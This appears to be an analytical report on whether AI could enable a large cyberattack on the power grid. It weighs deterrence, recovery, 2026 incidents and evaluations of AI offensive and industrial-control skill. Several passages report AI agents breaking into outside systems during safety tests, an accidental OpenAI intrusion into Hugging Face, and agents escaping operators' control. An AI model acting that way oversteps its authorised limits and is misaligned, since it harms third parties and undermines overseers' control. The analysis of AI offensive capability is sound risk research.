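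AI could also ease Maschmeyer's trade-off for attackers. Highly autonomous agents will speed up cyber operations, according to an article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal. If preparation took six weeks instead of six months, attackers could attack sooner with the same damage and control, or use the saved time to gain more control. But they would still have to choose between speed, damage and control. Maschmeyer argues that the trade-off exists because cyber operations depend on secrecy, and a program exploring a network has to stay hidden just as a person does.

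A faster tool also doesn't shorten a delay that comes from waiting for permission. One remedy proposed in War on the Rocks is to push authority down to the people who can use it. Letting AI agents decide for themselves would be an extreme version of this. It would remove the delay, but the commander would again lose some control over what the force does and when.

The infrastructure for an attack is harder for AI to provide. A model can help design a test environment, but to learn how a particular plant will respond, a team needs accurate information about that plant and perhaps some of the same equipment. Even a very capable model also doesn't give a private group the legal protection that a state's own hackers have.

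Human operators also limit what attackers can do, even as attackers become more capable. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that operators are currently a non-digital barrier between attackers and physical effects, and that they help keep services running during and after an attack. An attacker targeting many sites has to deal with operators at each one, which adds to the work. Owners could weaken this barrier by giving operators' tasks to AI systems, since AI components are notoriously vulnerable to attack. The paper also assumes that AI would raise defenders' skills as well as terrorists', with the largest gains at small and medium-sized organisations that are short of money and expertise. These organisations run much of the country's critical infrastructure.

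| Limit | Could AI relax it? |
|---|---|
| Too few technical specialists | Yes, and it already does for simple, repeated work |
| Time needed to prepare | Partly, though faster work may mean less control |
| Managing many different pieces of work | Possibly, if agents can manage one another |
| Permission and lines of authority | Only if commanders delegate decisions to agents |
| Infrastructure, legal cover and site-specific information | Not much |
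| Human operators at each site | Not by helping attackers, but owners' own use of AI might |

### Could many AI agents be the organisation?

The main reply to GovAI is that an attacker with enough AI agents would not need to recruit an organisation. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI-driven programs could coordinate attacks on multiple targets at once, which could let individuals cause disruptions that only governments could cause before. If one copy of a model can do a specialist's job, a thousand copies can do a thousand such jobs, and other copies can manage them.

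This view has considerable merit. Copies of a model don't have to be recruited or individually trained, have no disputes over rank, and can all start on the same day. They can read one another's notes in full, which preserves some of the information that would be lost in passing through layers of human managers. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build agents that divide up large projects, and an attacker could benefit from that progress without paying for the research. The gap Smeets describes between the states that have a cyber command and the states that achieve much with one might then begin to close.

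The best-known evidence is probably a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work against roughly 30 organisations around the world. That number is already within GovAI's "dozens". The Just Security article suggests reading the campaign as a state experimenting with autonomous capabilities piece by piece.

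But this campaign was espionage, which can be worthwhile even if most of the intrusions fail. Anthropic reported that the intruders succeeded in only a small number of cases. A spy who gets into three organisations out of 30 still has three sets of secrets and may be satisfied. To cause a blackout, enough of the attacks must succeed in the same period, so 27 failures out of 30 would probably ruin the plan. The campaign therefore shows that AI can run many operations at once, but not that it can combine them to produce a single effect. People also chose the targets, with a state behind them.

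Groups of agents can also fail in ways that single agents don't. A separate article in Just Security, on partnerships between governments and companies, warns that operators could lose control of AI agents because the agents are misaligned, because an adversary exploits them or because several agents interact badly. It cites recent hacking incidents that affected third parties as evidence that misalignment and failures among multiple agents are already happening. Copies of one model may also share a mistaken belief, whereas someone on a human team with varied backgrounds is more likely to object.

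Whoever directs the agents has to rely on what they report. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, raised a similar concern in Axios about people who must decide whether to act on information from a machine. An attacker with a hundred agents and no staff would struggle to check whether the agents' reports of success were true. Hiring people to check them would bring back some of the organisation that the agents were supposed to replace.

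GovAI does not rule out that AI could supply the missing capacity. But it argues that a system able to give lower-skilled actors what they need for a $100 billion grid attack would probably pose more serious risks in other domains as well. This is partly why it advises against tying costly safeguards to this one scenario. Halstead made a similar point to Transformer in 2025, saying that a world in which AI could get into the most secure systems was "very close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

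This is a reasonable view of what governments and AI companies should worry about first, but it is less satisfying on whether the barrier will last. The grid would be no safer if such a system were also dangerous in other ways, and the comparison with AGI reassures only those who think AGI is a long way off. GovAI's claim is strongest as a description of the work an attack requires, whether people or AI systems do it. It gives much less reason to think that people will always have to do that work.

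The answer also concerns actors at the two ends of RAND's scale, and AI may make more difference in the middle. A criminal group with ten experienced members, or one of the dozens of states whose cyber commands have achieved little, already has managers, money and some specialists. It may need agents only to fill gaps in its staff, and its people could still notice the agents' mistakes. Filling those gaps is easier than turning an amateur into an OC5 operation, and a model could probably do it long before it could replace the whole organisation. This might enable such a group to carry out a $10 billion attack but not a $100 billion one.

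However, GovAI thinks the most capable states may already have the capacity for a $100 billion attack. More help from AI might make such an attack cheaper for them, but GovAI considers the effect on the overall risk unclear. It says the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to make these states much less willing to launch one outside active conflict.

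## The view that motive, defence and recovery limit the damage

GovAI suspects that the most capable states could already cause a $100 billion blackout. If so, something other than a lack of ability has prevented one. Some analysts think that those who could do the most damage have good reasons not to, and that defenders repair the damage that others cause. On this view, a better AI model matters less than it seems to, because it doesn't give an attacker a reason to attack or a way to stop the victim from recovering.

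### Why capable attackers hold back

General Paul Nakasone, who used to run the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, told Axios in February 2026 that states know the risks of attacking the United States directly. He said the country would respond, and not necessarily only in cyberspace.

China is probably the best example. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* describes strong evidence that Chinese hackers have got into American infrastructure, including energy systems, and positioned themselves there without causing any outages. They evidently have access, so something else must explain why they haven't used it. But CSIS also thinks China is preparing to disrupt these systems early in a future conflict. If so, China's restraint is less reassuring than a decision never to attack would be.

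A toy calculation shows how this kind of deterrence works. Suppose a government would gain 10 units from an attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. The attack is worthwhile on average only if the chance of retaliation is below 10%. If AI made the attack twice as useful, the threshold would rise to 20%, but a government that thought retaliation likely would still be deterred. AI could weaken deterrence more by making attacks harder to trace, as Brundage and colleagues expect, because that would lower the chance of retaliation.

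Criminals have a different reason to avoid ruining their victims, which is that they don't profit from the ruin. CSIS puts the ransom in the Colonial Pipeline case at about $4.5 million and the indirect costs somewhere between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Even if those costs came to only $450 million, the ransom was 1% of that, and the damage brought in the federal government. However, criminals don't pay for the damage either, so they have little reason to be careful and may cause far more of it than they intended.

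The profit motive can also distract hackers who work for a state. In August 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned members of a hacking group run by Iran's intelligence ministry and said that greed had led some of them to put their own profits ahead of the ministry's operations (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*).

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against several infrastructure sectors (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The harm described was the theft of sensitive data, not a loss of service. This fits the view that motive limits attacks, since people with better tools would then do more of what was already profitable. But two months is a short time, and someone who breaks in to steal data could later use the same access for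 sabotage, or sell that access.

### What hurricanes suggest about blackouts

Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent who also works in reinsurance, thinks people exaggerate what a cyberattack on the grid would do. In *Lights Out* (2025), he examined the fear that a hostile state could black out a country and so set off civil unrest. Nobody has ever done this, so he looked for the closest real cases of each step.

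He took his data on attacks from a database kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, which lists 873 cyber incidents from 2005 to 2023. Only eight of them, less than 1%, involved sabotage or the destruction of data at energy infrastructure. To study the consequences, he compared three blackouts, only one of which was caused by a cyberattack.

| Event | Who lost power | For how long | Economic loss |
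|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout in North America, 2003 | 50 million people | At least 29 hours | Under $10 billion |
| Hurricane Ida in Louisiana, 2021 | More than 1 million households | More than a week | $27–40 billion, including storm damage |
| Cyberattack in Ukraine, 2015 | 230,000 people | 1 to 6 hours | No figure available |

None of the three led to civil unrest. Louisiana had been through another major hurricane and a pandemic in the year before Ida, and the blackout came during extreme heat, so if a long power cut were enough to start riots, it should have started them there. Johansmeyer found one clear counterexample, the New York blackout of 1977, when unrest may have caused up to 80% of the economic damage. He knows of no comparable riot after any blackout since.

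The gap between Ida and the Ukrainian attack is larger than he suggests. He says a quarter as many lost power in Ukraine as in Louisiana, but this compares people in Ukraine with households in Louisiana. If each household had 2.5 members, the fraction is about a tenth. Measured in customer-hours, Ida's outage was at least 120 times as large.

Johansmeyer's explanation is reversibility, or how easily and quickly a victim can undo the damage. A hurricane knocks down lines that crews must rebuild, while a cyberattack often leaves the equipment intact. He concludes that defenders should aim for and rehearse a recovery so fast that an attack achieves little, rather than try to prevent every intrusion.

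He also credits defenders with the fall in losses over the past two decades. By his count, cyber events that each cost at least $800 million have caused about $326 billion of losses since 1998, more than 90% of it between 1998 and 2008. Losses over the next 16 years came to less than $33 billion, about $10 billion of it from NotPetya. Better security may well be the reason. But attackers may also have moved to crimes such as ransomware, which hit victims one at a time and rarely cost $800 million, which would make motive part of the reason for the decline.

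The study is more convincing about riots than about damage in general. Ida caused more than 80 deaths, some of them from heat, and people did not riot. A blackout can therefore be a disaster and still count as reassuring in this comparison. The figures for 2003 make GovAI's scenario look more extreme as well as less likely. If that blackout lasted 29 hours instead of Knake's four days, the scenario is nearly 12 times as large in person-hours, so past blackouts are a weaker guide to what it would be like.

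Unlike a hurricane, an attacker can also try to stop the repair crews. The closest example is a Russian attack on Ukraine's grid in April 2022, which was meant to hinder restoration as well as cut the power. It failed, but it could have affected 2 million people, almost nine times as many as in 2015. Johansmeyer thinks that even if the attack had succeeded, the outage would probably have lasted less than a week. He bases this partly on how long power was out after Hurricane Ida, which is weak evidence about an outage that someone is trying to prolong.

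Later that year, Russian missiles and bombs cut off power to 4.5 million Ukrainians. Johansmeyer takes this as a sign that a state that wants a blackout has better ways to cause one than hacking. He is probably right about neighbours at war, but the argument is weaker when the attacker's missiles and bombs can't reach the target. CSIS notes that Iran has no long-range weapons able to damage energy infrastructure inside the United States. A cyberattack is therefore one of the few ways Iran could attack an American utility.

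### The attacks on water systems and a British power plant in 2026

The United States began airstrikes on Iran in February 2026. In the last week of July, hackers interfered with technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota (CBS News, *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*, 2026). As of 30 July, the authorities did not yet know who was responsible (Associated Press, *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers*, 2026). A memo sent to the water industry mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence that it was behind the attack, according to DiMolfetta, who obtained a copy (*CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, 2026).

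The number of known victims then grew quickly. On 1 August, Ynet's *Iran suspected in cyberattack on US water systems* (2026) reported victims in at least seven states, and officials said that water supplies remained safe and that they had not definitively attributed the attacks. By 4 September, the known victims included more than 100 organisations in at least 12 states, and US officials were attributing the campaign to Iran, according to *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks* (Greig, 2026).

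The campaign was large, with intrusions at 100 organisations, but it disrupted far less service than the Ukrainian power cuts. Sabin reported that the hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. These accounts do not include the total number of people affected or how long the effects lasted.

The British attack, also in July, shut down a small power plant for four days. The Telegraph blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government confirmed the incident but had not formally attributed it to anyone by 24 August. A spokesperson said that the wider energy system was never at risk, and nobody lost power.

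The Financial Times described the plant as a peaker, which runs only when demand is high. Britain has dozens of these, and many run for just a few hours a week. One that runs for five hours a week would lose about three hours of generation if it were shut for four days. Even so, Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks called the attack a "major escalation" from the attacks on water utilities, because someone who understood the systems at such a plant could do real damage. He had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

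### Whether AI had anything to do with it

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the water attacks showed how badly the debate had gone wrong. He wrote *Control. Ownership. Perspective* in August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during safety tests. He argued that the tests had done negligible harm and had taken place under artificial conditions. Meanwhile, Iran had apparently come close to cutting off water to ordinary Americans, and only considerable recovery work had prevented it. Martin wrote that this episode "had nothing whatsoever to do with AI", and he wondered whether that was why it received so little attention.

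Martin gave no evidence that AI was not involved, and he acknowledged that the full picture was unclear. On 19 August, shortly after he wrote, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial equipment in the United States. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that the agencies called this "an active threat" but did not identify the hackers. They also described much of the activity as preparation. Sabin makes the link to the water attacks, writing that the same kind of equipment had played a key role in them.

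So Martin's claim was probably too strong. AI may well have helped some of these hackers, though nobody has shown publicly that it caused any particular disruption. The published reports on the British plant contain no evidence about whether AI was involved.

His larger point still holds, because an attacker can use AI without needing it. US officials had already accused an Iranian group of attacking American water utilities in 2023 and 2024, when AI models were much weaker. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) describes this year's attacks as "months in the making", which suggests patience as much as new technology. If AI made a difference, it probably let the hackers reach more sites, which Murray and colleagues would call volume uplift. The utilities already had these weaknesses and would have had to fix them anyway.

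### When deterrence fails

Retaliation deters a government only if it would leave it worse off. In the toy calculation, the attacker lost 100 units to retaliation, but a country already under bombardment has lost much of that whether or not it attacks. If it would lose only 15 more, an attack that gains it 10 is worthwhile unless retaliation is more than 67% likely. Before the water attacks, CSIS warned that Iran might turn to disruptive cyberattacks as it lost other ways to respond.

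The war with Iran is therefore a good test of this view, but the result doesn't clearly support it. The Treasury says that Iran's political goals include harming American civilians. If that is right, Iran had a motive and little left to fear, yet it caused only some changes in water pressure and a few boil-water notices. Perhaps it held back because the United States could still escalate, or perhaps the utilities recovered before anything worse happened, as Martin believed. But Iran may also have done as much as it could, in which case the limit was ability. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and how much a better AI model would help Iran depends on the answer.

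Deterrence also protects some countries better than others. In January 2026, US Cyber Command reportedly turned the power off and on in Venezuela to support the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. CSIS quotes President Trump attributing the blackout to "a certain expertise that we have". Venezuela could do little to retaliate. States that can cause a blackout therefore sometimes do so when it serves a military purpose and they have little to fear from the victim. The blackout supported a single raid, and a government with such a narrow aim has no use for a week-long national blackout.

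An attack could also happen by accident. Nakasone told Axios that a state that had broken into systems critical to food and water might cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. The experts Axios interviewed tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. The threat of retaliation can persuade a government to be careful with its agents, but it can't stop accidents that the government fails to prevent.

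The victim might not treat such an outage as an accident, either. Martin points out that Western governments blamed Russia for the worldwide damage from NotPetya, and North Korea for WannaCry, another malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, though no one thinks either country intended most of the damage. He thinks the owners of AI agents should likewise be held responsible for what their agents do. This principle should make states more cautious in peacetime. In a crisis, however, it means that a malfunction could bring the same response as a deliberate attack, and the government responsible might have only hours to convince its opponent that it was an accident.

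Against non-state groups that retaliation can't reach, this view has to rely on defence and recovery.

### How long operators can cope

Ukraine's operators restored power within hours in 2015 by running the grid manually. Many other operators could not do this for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, only 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, though some of the rest could presumably keep part of their service going. Forty-eight hours is eight times as long as the Ukrainian blackout but less than a third of the week in GovAI's scenario. Manual operation therefore seems to be a good response to the attacks that have happened so far, but not to the kind that people fear.

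CSIS notes that shortages of replacement parts and the age of much American equipment slow recovery when infrastructure is physically damaged. Johansmeyer's argument that the damage is reversible therefore depends partly on attackers lacking the industrial skill to do lasting harm. If AI gave them that skill, attacks would become more serious and recovery would take longer.

Recovery also depends on how many places need help at once. Johansmeyer says that unaffected regions send aid after a hurricane. If a blackout covered 100 million people, fewer regions could send aid, and their utilities might want to keep their crews at home in case they were attacked next.

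Suppose the available crews can restore ten sites a day. If attackers disable ten sites, each is out for a day, for a total of ten site-days. If they disable 100, the last ten are out for ten days and the total is 550 site-days. Ten times as many sites means 55 times as much disruption, even though each attack is just as easy to reverse. An increase in the number of attacks, which is what AI seems to provide most readily, could therefore turn a series of small incidents into a large one. Some of the former officials who spoke to Axios similarly worried that a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one big one.

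More crews, spare parts and practice would reduce this effect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say the most neglected defence against AI risks is societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and keep working. They are writing about AI in general, not power grids, and a neglected defence won't necessarily work. But the SANS figure suggests that operators have a lot of room to improve. Better recovery would help whether the damage came from a state, a criminal gang, an AI agent released by accident or a hurricane.

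The water utilities that most need such help can least afford it. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026), published in October, proposed a five-part federal plan with stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. But in August, Mayuresh Dani of the security firm Qualys had told Sabin that recent federal cuts to cybersecurity resources, and uncertainty over grants to states and towns, were leaving communities more vulnerable.

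## Do AI systems have the programming and industrial skill?

Analysts who think skill is the main barrier expect AI to remove it, so it matters how much of that skill AI models now have. An attack on infrastructure takes at least three skills: writing software, finding and exploiting flaws in the victim's IT, and understanding industrial equipment well enough to cause a physical effect. A model could be excellent at writing software but very poor with industrial equipment, and most published tests measure only one of these skills. The 73% success rate that CSIS cited, for instance, comes from exercises in exploiting flaws in computer systems, which don't test knowledge of how a water plant works.

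### Writing software

The best evidence on this skill comes from real intruders. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a still-unidentified intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the intruder's entire 17,000-line main program and refined it during the operation in response to results.

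A programmer who finished 100 lines a day would need 170 working days, or about eight months, to write about 17,000 lines. The whole campaign lasted about three months. AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be, so this comparison overstates the model's productivity, but one person could hardly have written such a program by hand in three months.

Many other attackers have used AI. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Between them, the users had asked AI for help with all 14 categories of attacker behaviour in a standard catalogue, from researching a victim to doing the final damage. Anthropic picked accounts whose activity it knew in some detail, so they may not be typical, and the help the users got may not have been any good. Still, nothing in this evidence suggests that attackers lack software once they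 have a capable model that complies with their requests.

Denning found many free hacking tools in 2000, so programming was probably never the scarcest of the three skills. A model can write a new tool to order and fix it when it fails, which is better than downloading one, but people who lacked only a program could often get one before such models existed.

### Finding and using flaws in IT systems

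AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests this skill with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The tasks have four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert tasks. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded at them 73% of the time.

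The benefit of repeated attempts depends on how much the success rate behind that average varies between tasks. If the model had a 73% chance on every task, three independent attempts would give it a 98% chance of solving any given task. If it always solved 73% of the tasks and never solved the rest, more attempts would not help. The truth is probably somewhere in between. In a real attack, extra attempts also increase the risk of detection.

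AISI's capture-the-flag exercises test particular skills in isolation. The institute also ran Mythos Preview on simulated networks, but these had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

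Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, but some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence from June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review's main contribution is to distinguish between finding a flaw and exploiting one.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of how well models exploit flaws. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of it. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they saw results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the older tests were also so nearly solved that their results barely distinguished the models.

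The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May, just after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. But Anthropic had offered those partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much looking for them. The maintainers of curl, one of the world's most heavily audited code libraries, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

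Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage more likely lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This may matter more to a novice than to an expert, who can pick out the real flaws from a list of suspected ones. If a model goes on to exploit a flaw, the flaw must be real, so a novice doesn't need the skill to check.

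Forescout, a security company, found a similar pattern when it repeated its tests after a year. Of the 50 models it tested in 2025, 55% failed at basic research into flaws and 93% failed to develop a way to exploit one. According to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, every model in the 2026 tests completed both research tasks, but only half produced a simple exploit without help.

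If progress had only stayed on trend, an ordinary leading model would have closed Mythos Preview's seven-month lead by about November 2026. The newest results show at least that much progress. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security controls than the one in the April tests, and its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, failed every time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a blog post addressed to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

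AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so members of the public might not be able to get the same performance from them. But the result weakens the most natural objection to the April figures, that the targets were too easy.

Test scores can overstate how well a model copes outside the laboratory, but they seem to have been a fair guide in one real intrusion. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to expect that leading models could carry out that kind of attack on an outside company.

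### Understanding industrial equipment

Help Net Security drew on a survey of incidents by the security firm Kaspersky to argue that knowledge of the machinery separates harmful industrial attacks from the rest. People usually acquire that knowledge by working in an industry for years, and few attackers have done so. This supports the view that the scarce skill is industrial.

One of the Mexican intrusions suggests that AI is beginning to change this. The intruder was looking for data to steal from a municipal water utility in Monterrey, and apparently had no plans to target OT until the utility's network turned out to have a connection to it. Claude identified the connection as valuable. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, the industrial security firm that examined the case, calls it an early real-world observation of someone using commercial AI tools to identify and target OT.

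However, recognising industrial equipment is much easier than using it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* describes a "significant compromise" of the utility's IT but only an attempted attack on its OT. The case is good evidence that a model can draw an ordinary thief's attention to a plant, but it does little to show that a model can teach the thief to run one.

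The largest published test of industrial skill came in October 2026 from Frenos, a company that sells security testing for OT. Frenos gave ten AI models information about possible targets and asked them to work out how to achieve specific objectives. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, and in 2,520 of these the model had to produce a complete plan. Sabin reported these success rates for complete plans:

| Models | Success rate |
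|---|---|
| Three models, which the article does not place in any group | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone with the right hardware can download and run an open-weight model, while people can use a closed model only through the company that runs it. Frenos did not name the models it tested, but the three that succeeded about 90% of the time must be closed, because the best open-weight models did far worse. They also cannot be the three that Frenos placed at the frontier, which all scored below 32%. Sabin's article begins by describing "top-tier frontier models" as dangerously good at such planning, so Frenos probably put the three most successful models in a class above those it simply called frontier.

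The best US open-weight model scored 5.2%, so any other US open-weight models scored the same or lower.

It is odd that a foreign open-weight model beat three supposedly frontier ones, especially as AISI has found open-weight models some months behind on IT tasks. Part of the gap could be chance. If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model had 252, and two equally good models could easily score as far apart as 31.9% and 36.2%. Refusals could also have contributed. If a model that declined to plan an attack scored the same as one that didn't know how, some of the low scores reflect unwillingness rather than lack of skill. Neither explanation undermines the main result, because chance could not plausibly raise a score from 30% to 90%, and refusals could only have made the models look less able.

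Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming the owners of industrial plants, though this doesn't clearly bias its comparison between models. Harry Thomas, its co-founder, said the researchers had used a fairly simple setup that more sophisticated tools could improve on. A more serious limitation is that Frenos tested only planning. Nobody carried out the plans, so errors that would only show up on real equipment may have gone unnoticed. The models were also given information about the target that a real attacker would have to collect.

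Another test from the same month went further. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes an experiment in which the consultancy Booz Allen let AI models act on industrial systems in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, found their way around unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. They got from a breach at the edge of the network to the part that controlled the equipment in just over 16 minutes.

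Eight successes out of eight is impressive, but the sample is small. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar tasks, a model that succeeded 69% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of a perfect score. More importantly, moving a piece of equipment might not cut off a town's water, because a real plant has protective systems, spare capacity, and operators who can take over by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015.

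Two other results support this. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a September report in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against the kind of controllers that water utilities use. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete AISI's simulated industrial network, but AISI warned against reading much into this because the model got stuck on the IT parts and so was not really tested on the industrial ones. According to Epoch AI, by June the model had completed the whole network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

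### The August 2026 advisory on industrial controllers

The most authoritative evidence that some attackers are using AI in this way outside the laboratory is an advisory that five US agencies issued on 19 August 2026. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A) describes hackers using AI-written scripts against programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and other machinery. The hackers most often targeted controllers in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

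The agencies had observed the hackers learning about the facilities, and testing and refining their methods. They judged that the hackers were probably preparing to disrupt operations later.

The agencies described only potential harm, such as damaged equipment, safety incidents and long stoppages. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

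In April, CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reported disruption and financial loss in several sectors, but its account of how this happened does not involve AI. The official evidence of harm and the official evidence of AI use therefore come from different advisories. The same hackers may be responsible for the activity described in both, but the agencies did not identify the hackers in the August advisory.

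The agencies stated as fact that the hackers had used AI, and they are in a better position than most to know. They did not explain publicly how they recognised AI-written scripts or say which model had produced them. They also called AI-written scripts an advance that was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" for such work. This claim is harder to support from the scripts alone, because an expert who uses a model to save time and a beginner who can't program may end up with much the same script. To know how much expertise AI had replaced, investigators would need to know how skilled the hackers already were.

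Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the main barrier was now time rather than expertise, and that the time needed was shrinking. He described the activity as the first half of an operation and said the second half was easy once the first was done. If Help Net Security is right, the second half is harder than the first, because it depends on years of experience with the machinery.

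They can both be right, because the skill needed depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who has access to a controller and will settle for any disturbance may need very little more, as Knake's warning about fragile equipment implies. To keep a particular service off, the attacker has to understand the process, anticipate what the operators will do and avoid causing a fault that they can simply reset.

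### Where skill still limits attackers

Writing software no longer limits an attacker who has a capable and cooperative model. Neither does finding and using flaws in IT when the victim is poorly protected, as many infrastructure owners are. The December results suggest that the strongest models also have the skill to do this against better defences. Apart from skill, an attacker still has to get hold of such a model and get past its safeguards.

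Industrial skill is the difficult case because it requires both general knowledge of a type of equipment and detailed knowledge of one plant. The October tests are strong evidence that the best models have most of the general knowledge. Only a year or two ago, it was reasonable to think that models would help least with this part of an attack.

Even a more intelligent model can't deduce some facts about a particular plant. If an engineer changed a pump's behaviour ten years ago and never updated the drawings, the model would have to discover the change from the plant itself. AI may be good at such work. Thomas told Sabin that AI has no trouble with patience, and Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin said that agents can already do reconnaissance and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. But the model would first need access, and would then have to stay hidden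 while it looked.

An amateur also cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. Suppose a model produces a sound plan 36.2% of the time, like the best foreign open-weight model in the Frenos study. Five independent attempts would have an 89% chance of including at least one sound plan, and on average about two would be sound. A control engineer could probably pick those out, but an amateur would have no good way to choose. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the amateur can use the first answer, so the improvement from 36% to 90% helps amateurs much more than it helps experts.

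Experienced criminal groups may gain the most from a model's industrial skill, because they already know how to break into company networks but have probably never employed a control engineer. Amateurs also gain a lot of skill, perhaps enough to disturb a poorly protected plant. But none of these tests showed a model keeping a real service down while experienced operators worked to restore it, and GovAI's scenario would require that for a week.

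## Can an AI system sustain a long operation?

A model can pass tests of every individual skill and still fail at an operation that takes weeks. The attackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 prepared for about six months, during which they had to remember what they had learned, notice when something had gone wrong, and keep deciding what to do next. If AI systems can't do these things on their own, an attacker still needs people who can.

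### Why a long operation is harder than its steps

If an operation has 32 steps and the attacker has a 95% chance of getting each one right, the chance of completing all of them without a second try is only 19%. At 99% per step, it is 72%. A small difference in reliability per step can therefore decide whether a long operation succeeds.

Recovering from errors affects the chance of success even more. An attacker who gets each step right 95% of the time, but notices every failure and can retry once, finishes all 32 steps 92% of the time, more often than an attacker who is right 99% of the time but can't retry. Retrying only helps if the attacker notices the failure, and a model that treats a failed step as successful will base later steps on it.

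Keeping track of a long task is also hard. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it has to work from its own notes and may lose track of what it was asked to do. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a new message from the user as a new goal and dropped the original request or its constraints. It says GPT-6 Astra does this less, though OpenAI is describing its own product.

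An AI system running a long operation also has to choose what to do next. Tests of a single skill usually remove this choice by giving the model a system known to have a flaw. In a real network, most computers are of no use to an intruder, who has to decide when to give up on one and try another.

### How researchers measure a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates time horizons using self-contained tasks that each require a model to find and exploit a weakness. AISI gives each task a human completion time, runs the models on all of them, and uses the success rates to estimate the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 80%.

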